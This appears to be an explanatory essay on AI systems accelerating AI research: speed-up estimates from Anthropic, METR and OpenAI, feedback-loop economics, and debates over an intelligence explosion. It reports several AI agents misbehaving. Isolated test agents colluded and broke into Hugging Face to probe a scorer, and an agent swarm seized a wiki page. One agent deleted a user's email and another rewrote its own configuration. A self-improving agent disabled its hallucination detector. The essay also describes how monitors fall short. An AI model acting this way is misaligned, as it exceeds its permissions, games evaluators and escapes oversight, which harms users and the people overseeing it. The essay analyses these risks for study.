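In the last of these, Gemini wrote code that helps to train later versions of Gemini, but the effect is small. The two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Other inputs also grow far more quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 1% gain equals two or three days of growth in compute.

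In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues reported that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its next TPUs, and that one circuit it proposed, which Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive, has gone into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small store of fast memory), which had previously taken people months. It cut the data that Google's Spanner database writes to disk for each request by 20%. Gains can be larger elsewhere, perhaps where engineers have optimised less. For example, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

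All these figures come from Google or its customers, and the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training. The update also doesn't show that the loop gets stronger with each cycle. Stronger language models help AlphaEvolve's search, but nobody has published how much each generation of Gemini adds. People also decide which results to use.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index that covers its whole research process. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes the AI as "leading" the work.

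By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March, which makes the rise even steeper.)

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The records may leave out a lot of human direction, such as a conversation about why an approach wouldn't work. It would be useful for people outside the company to rate a sample of the same tasks.

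The share of the work that AI leads, here a quarter, also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose AI makes 26% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.74 + 0.026 = 0.766 of the original time, so it goes about 1.3 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports this kind of limit at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code.

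Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development either, as Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself*. It describes one such benchmark, CORE-Bench, in which a model reruns the code behind a published paper and checks that it gets the same results. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Anthropic's direct estimates of the speed-up have been more modest than the index might suggest. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

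### METR's estimate of the speed-up

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. This was partly because the report relied on a small staff survey that asked coarse questions.

At Anthropic's invitation, METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to late October, studying internal data and interviewing staff. In its November 5 report, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

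The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The table compares the estimates.

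| When (2026) | Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic staff, in a survey | their own productivity | about 4 times |
| August | Anthropic | its research as a whole | significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| September | Anthropic | its research as a whole | at least 1.5 times |
| October | Anthropic staff, in Slack polls | their own productivity | about 12 times |
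| November | METR | growth in models' abilities | about 2 times |

METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity doesn't measure how fast a company works.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's earlier view that AI had not yet doubled its speed, especially since METR looked at newer models. METR was told that most of the gain comes from people working with AI assistants, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

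The estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae reports that METR warns the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the estimate may understate future progress if AI takes over more research tasks.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis. According to Globaia, Anthropic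 also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached conclusions on it.

The evidence for a speed-up also depends partly on models that only Anthropic can use. A system card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace.

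METR is more independent than the company, but not entirely separate from it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's team also disagreed on some points. I would still give its estimate more weight than any other in the table, because METR had internal data and the freedom to reach its own conclusions.

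### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published measures of activity rather than of overall speed-up. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims that, by its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

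By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so four agents running for six hours each add up to three agent-workdays. This measures running time, not how much useful work the agents do. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

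The data on success are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition includes tasks that take a few days, and it is unclear how independently the intern handles those.

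People still do most of the high-level planning, which makes up very little of what the agents write. Researchers are running more experiments, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute has grown too. It cautions that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI must help with AI research before progress can accelerate by itself. Most of them are economists, and the lead author works at METR. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers, the amount of compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

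Their basic loop has three links:

1. More capable AI raises research effort, which combines the work of people, AI agents and experiments.
2. More research effort improves algorithms, so that reaching a given level of ability takes less training compute.
3. Better algorithms make the next AI more capable.

Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop:

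strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

Progress accelerates only if the strength is above 1. Below 1, growth slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas increases faster than AI's ability to find them.

Cunningham and colleagues then put in rough numbers. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both about tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. Comparing models on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives 6.5 for the third link. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if

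1 × x × 6.5 > 1

or x > 0.15, where x is the gain in research effort from one more point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this test, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, which raises the index by about 4.5 points. Further improvements are then harder to find, so research effort must roughly double to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort comes close to doubling. If each point adds 9%, effort rises by only about half (1.09^4.5 ≈ 1.47), and progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

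The 9% figure is their rough estimate for recent years. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. In the April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is close to 4. The strength of the loop would then be about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% a point.

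They nevertheless think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over the past two years could therefore understate the loop's current strength. At 15% per point, 16 points on the index would multiply productivity by about nine, and respondents to the October polls at Anthropic gave a larger number. But they were using a stronger internal model, whose extra points on the index would raise the required multiple, and informal polls are weak evidence.

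METR's later estimate that progress has doubled is consistent with this calculation. In the same model, if people and compute keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of strength s multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1/(1 − s). A loop that strengthened from 0 to 0.5 would eventually double the pace and then hold it there. At 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast but still not self-sustaining. So the pace could become very hard to manage long before the loop crosses the threshold.

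The most important number, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, is also the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on it. The 6.5 is also open to doubt because it rests on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Other research suggests that some of them help mainly in very large training runs, in which case progress could stall without more compute.

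The loop can also weaken as it runs. If a kernel uses a chip at 50% of its full efficiency, AI research can at most double its speed on that chip. AI might therefore bring rapid progress in the parts of training that are easy to measure, which stops when the other parts become the bottleneck. The improvement might also stay narrow, with AI improving much more at optimising algorithms than at work that is hard to check. However, more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. This second loop is slower, but it could push the total above the threshold even if the research loop alone stayed below it.

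The model addresses speed and doesn't predict whether faster systems would exploit their evaluators, although Cunningham and colleagues note that a sudden jump in ability would leave less time to add safeguards. The model also measures something different from the ignition test on AIDE², which compared two agents' ability to make improvements and found no clear difference. A company can speed up as a whole even if no single agent in it has become better at rewriting itself.

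### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR both published reports on the incident in August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

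OpenAI was evaluating existing agents, not running an evolutionary search that bred new versions from the highest scorers, and the incident is not evidence that self-modification makes agents more dangerous. METR judged the agents' motive from their recorded behaviour and reasoning, which may not reveal everything that drove them.

It does show that capable agents may go to great lengths to learn about an evaluator. This matters for self-improving systems because some of the best defences, such as AIDE²'s private scores, depend on secrecy, which works only if agents can't break out and find the hidden scorer. The messages are also a concern because an evolved exploit normally spreads from parent to offspring, while agents that can talk to each other could share one within a single generation.

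OpenAI responded by temporarily shutting down part of its training infrastructure and pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence about the model's hacking ability. The following week, the computation allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but about 85% of the freed computation went to other models. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory's overall research.

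The public still depends heavily on the companies for information about such events. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

According to figures published by Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor screened each action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. These figures show how much the company relies on AI to monitor AI, but they do not include harmful actions the monitors missed.

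## Expert judgement: how dangerous researchers think this is

Experiments, audits and company records describe existing systems. How dangerous later systems will be is partly a matter of judgement, and researchers who know the field well disagree. Some researchers who build these systems are worried. Jeff Clune, for example, co-wrote the papers on MAP-Elites and the Darwin Gödel Machine, as well as an early paper on the safety of open-ended search and a 2026 warning about runaway AI progress.

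### Creativity against control

In the early safety paper on this subject, Ecoffet and colleagues argued in 2020 that the creativity of open-ended search makes it both useful and hard to control. The designer of an open-ended search sets only the incentives and the environment, as a regulator does in an economy, whereas the designer of an ordinary learning system specifies the product. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, while the other has a central agency that assigns the research and restricts what scientists may share. The second society would probably make little progress, but the first might also invent new weapons and publish the designs.

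They find precedents for both success and failure in biology. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes shape the products of evolution afterwards. But an attempt to increase honey production created "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged ecosystems without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

The paper turns this general worry into problems that researchers could study on small systems:

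- Predictability. Run a search for a while, copy its state, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies end up in similar places, trial runs can help predict the real one.
- Dangerous discoveries. A search may have to try a harmful candidate to learn that it is harmful. A test could use a grid like that of MAP-Elites, and require the search to fill some cells with good designs without ever finding a good design for certain forbidden cells.
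- Interpretability. A search might invent a kind of network that existing tools cannot explain, so researchers need tools that adapt to new designs automatically.
- Transfer to the real world. Researchers could evolve agents in a crude simulator and test them in a more accurate one, for example by changing the physical constants in POET's obstacle courses.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and say it is unclear whether the tension can be resolved. They show that control is difficult, but not that the results will be dangerous. The test with forbidden cells seems especially useful, because a laboratory searching for new medicines would want to avoid new poisons.

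### Why a safety check may not last

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a stronger demand. They argue that testing a system once, before release, makes little sense if the system keeps changing. They start from the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues and add a measure of harm. Someone who has watched the system until time t estimates the risk of a future artifact A as

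R_t(A) = E[harm of A | what the observer knows at time t]

The artifact is acceptably safe if this estimate is at most some limit ε. A safety certificate fails if one future artifact is within the limit and a later one exceeds it.

This states the problem clearly but doesn't show that the problem will occur. A stream of circle packings can remain surprising without becoming harmful. Both estimates in the formula are also the observer's at time t, so the formula covers only dangers the observer already expects. It would be worse if the observer's estimate were wrong.

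Sheth and colleagues list seven risks: unpredictability, loss of control, changing values, poor traceability, wasted resources, harm to society, and trade-offs between speed, novelty and safety. Behaviours are hard to trace because small early differences can grow, so investigators may be unable to rerun a search and find a behaviour's source. Society could be harmed if discoveries arrive faster than people can understand them, or if people gradually adjust their values to suit what the machines produce.

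Their examples come from OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work in a user's own accounts. One agent was told to ask before acting, but lost that instruction when its memory filled up and the software compressed it. The agent began deleting the user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The first failure could happen to any long-running agent, open-ended or not. The second is closer to the drift that Gong and colleagues describe.

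Sheth and colleagues propose several remedies. Monitors that need little compute could check everything and pass suspicious cases to people or stronger models. The overseers could evolve along with the system. Designers could keep the search close to behaviour they know is safe, set rules that always apply, and limit how much each artifact may differ from the last. They should also keep testing the whole process while it runs.

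Some of these remedies have known weaknesses. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaced its reviewers as it ran, yet they still accepted about 90% of their own writers' papers. Limiting the size of each step doesn't limit the total distance, so a lineage could reach an exploit gradually.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. This is too strong, since a better checker can make a search for packings safer without making it slower or less inventive. Elsewhere they are more moderate and would allow freer exploration in art and games than in medicine or robotics. They also say they don't want to constrain development broadly, but they open by saying that the risks must be addressed "before further development", which is a much stronger demand than safety before deployment.

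They also say that cooperation in a controlled setting does not show that a group of agents is safe. This is their response to the view that such groups may learn to cooperate and so regulate themselves. The Hugging Face incident supports their point, since about 700 agents cooperated in the attack.

### Building safety into the exchange of knowledge

Hughes and colleagues take the risks seriously but think that superhuman AI requires open-endedness. By definition, such an AI would outperform every human on a wide range of tasks, so it would have to discover things that people don't know. A system trained on a fixed dataset eventually has nothing new to learn from it. People also rarely record the full process of developing an idea, so the right data would be hard to collect in advance. The system would have to form its own hypotheses and test them.

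They give AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human Go players, as a narrow example. People learned from its strategies, and it kept finding new ones that beat even those people. The argument that systems need new experience is persuasive, but it doesn't show how open-ended a system must be. Language models that learn from their own attempts at mathematics and programming already get some of that experience.

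Hughes and colleagues want to build in safety wherever people and AI create or exchange knowledge.

| Where knowledge moves | What could go wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds on AI discoveries | dangerous inventions, or agents that pursue the wrong goal | safer exploration and limits on side effects |
| People learn from AI | results become too complex to oversee | automated interpretability, or systems designed to teach |
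| AI learns from people | there is no clear objective for people to correct | human feedback during the search, and alerts about important results |
| Society adapts | institutions react too late | rules that governments can revise quickly |
| All of these together | safe parts interact badly | monitoring and fast, coordinated responses |

Their best argument is that safety and usefulness overlap. If people can no longer follow what a system produces, its output is no longer learnable for them, so by definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. The researchers treat safeguards as part of the minimum specification of a system worth building.

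But a system can keep running after it no longer meets the definition, and its owners may profit from results they don't understand, just as mathematicians already benefit from AlphaEvolve programs they can't explain. The incentive to keep people informed is therefore weaker than the definition implies.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper adds that self-improvement could be aimed at safety. Its experiment on fabricated tool use tried something like this, but the top-scoring agent had disabled the detector. Self-improvement can make a system safer only if its designers can measure safety in a way that the system can't cheat.

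### From Good's argument to a joint warning

All of these concerns would apply even if AI progress stayed at its present pace. A separate worry is that progress could accelerate out of control. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* quotes I. J. Good's 1965 argument for this. An "ultraintelligent machine" would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

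Good's argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Each machine might be harder to improve than the last, so the gains could shrink. The economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected improvement to be spread across many projects. *From AGI to Superintelligence* later argued for rapid improvement, claiming that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

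In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) gave this worry unusually prominent support in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because companies can deploy a better program almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years.

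Their wording is more cautious than many summaries of the debate. They write that "preliminary evidence suggests" automating AI research could cause an explosion, and that automation "might soon trigger one", but they give no probability or date. They are more confident about the automation itself, writing that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years" and may take over the rest. Some "tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They think productivity gains so far are too small to start an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold.

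Some researchers fear three consequences. First, society would have less time to prepare. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, for example, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Second, people might lose control, because they would lose the skill to check research they no longer do, and because a misaligned system could corrupt its successors. Third, a state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

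Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, and letting outside auditors work inside some companies. They also want governments to prepare emergency plans and develop ways to slow or pause automated research, though they don't call for an immediate pause.

### The arithmetic behind the warning

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day. If an AI needs 500,000 tokens to do one day of a researcher's work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models.

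The effect of so many researchers depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort. The model is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Once AI does all the research, research effort E grows in proportion to software quality A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

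Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three areas of AI research in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

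The result is very sensitive to r. The three central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, to about 0.73 and 0.38. If r is 0.73 and β is still 1.01, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about eight years instead of 17 months.

The estimates may also be too high. Training compute grew quickly during the years they cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. The estimates also rely on the number of people publishing papers as a crude measure of research effort. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training, lower the estimates. Chan and colleagues discuss these limitations, and the calculation is best read as showing that an explosion is possible under plausible numbers.

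Training time is a further difficulty. In the 17-month scenario, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but large training runs can currently last three months or more. Companies could partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving a trained model instead of starting again, but nobody knows how far that can go. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can shoot up towards infinity only if the time needed for each trip around the loop falls rapidly towards zero. If each trip takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, which would be fast enough to cause problems.

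### The case for a slower loop

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and warns that forecasters have often underestimated it and that he may be doing the same.

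According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam has four main arguments. The first two are that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each increase in ability should speed up research by less than the last. The other two are that further acceleration would need exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

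The last argument now looks weaker. Naam's figures put the loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, below the threshold of 1. By the formula for steady growth in the previous section, such a loop would raise the long-run pace of progress by only 11–25%. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This estimate covers one company over a short period and doesn't directly measure the loop's strength, but it suggests a stronger loop than Naam's figures do. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures also put the loop closer to the threshold, though still below it.

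Naam's argument about diminishing returns holds up better. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found each unit of AI progress becoming more expensive, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the related argument that a runaway loop must be closed, produce bigger gains each time, and not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to break all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential. He still expects socially destabilising changes within a few years.

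Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automating AI research would produce an AI that is good at everything. He argues that an AI needs a supply of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt that a data centre could quickly produce a superhuman doctor or diplomat. It is less reassuring about programming and hacking, where a computer can generate many of the problems and check the answers.

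The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has answered the sceptics by comparing AI research to mathematics, Noahpinion reports. AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to research-level results within a few years, and Patel thinks the same persistence works in AI research. The analogy works for small experiments with clear results, but less well for ideas that researchers can test only in a huge training run, because trying thousands of them would cost too much.

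### What researchers say when asked

There is little survey evidence on whether the signatories of the 2026 paper are typical. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts. Twenty-three said that an intelligence explosion could follow if AI takes over AI research, and 20 called the risk "severe and urgent".

If the 25 experts were a random sample, a result of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 61% to 91%. The sample may not have been random, because experts who worry about a subject are often more willing to discuss it. Semafor also doesn't give the wording of the questions, which matters because someone who puts the chance of an explosion at 5% could still agree that automation "could" lead to one. The 23 answers therefore show that few of these experts dismiss the idea, but not that most expect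 it to happen.

Estimates of speed also vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimates that progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20. A year's progress would then take anywhere from six months to less than three weeks. Governments might manage the slower pace by speeding up their present procedures, but that would hardly be enough for the faster one.

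Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that after METR's report in November, Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. His change of view is informative because it goes against his earlier position, but one person's judgement can't settle how likely such a loss of control is.

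### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether evaluators can keep up with the systems. Hughes and colleagues hope to develop oversight together with the systems, while Sheth and colleagues fear that it will fall behind. Reed argues that poor evaluators can also slow real progress. An AI that gets no reliable feedback on its medical ideas may not become a brilliant doctor, but it may become very good at producing ideas that look brilliant to a flawed evaluator. Poor evaluation should therefore worry safety researchers, even if it reassures sceptics that progress will be slow.

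People also disagree about whether returns diminish fast enough to keep progress under control. Better data from AI companies could narrow this disagreement. The companies know how they divide their spending between people, experiments and automated researchers, and they could test whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. If small experiments don't, a shortage of computing power could stop a software explosion even with millions of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues want companies to report some of this information, which would also help sceptics test their case.

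The third disagreement is about whether people can follow the changes. Hughes and colleagues think designers can make systems that explain themselves, whereas Chan and colleagues expect people to lose expertise as they do less of the research. A slow loop gives people more time to read each change, but they still have to read it, because an agent that improves by only 1% a month can remove a permission check in any month.
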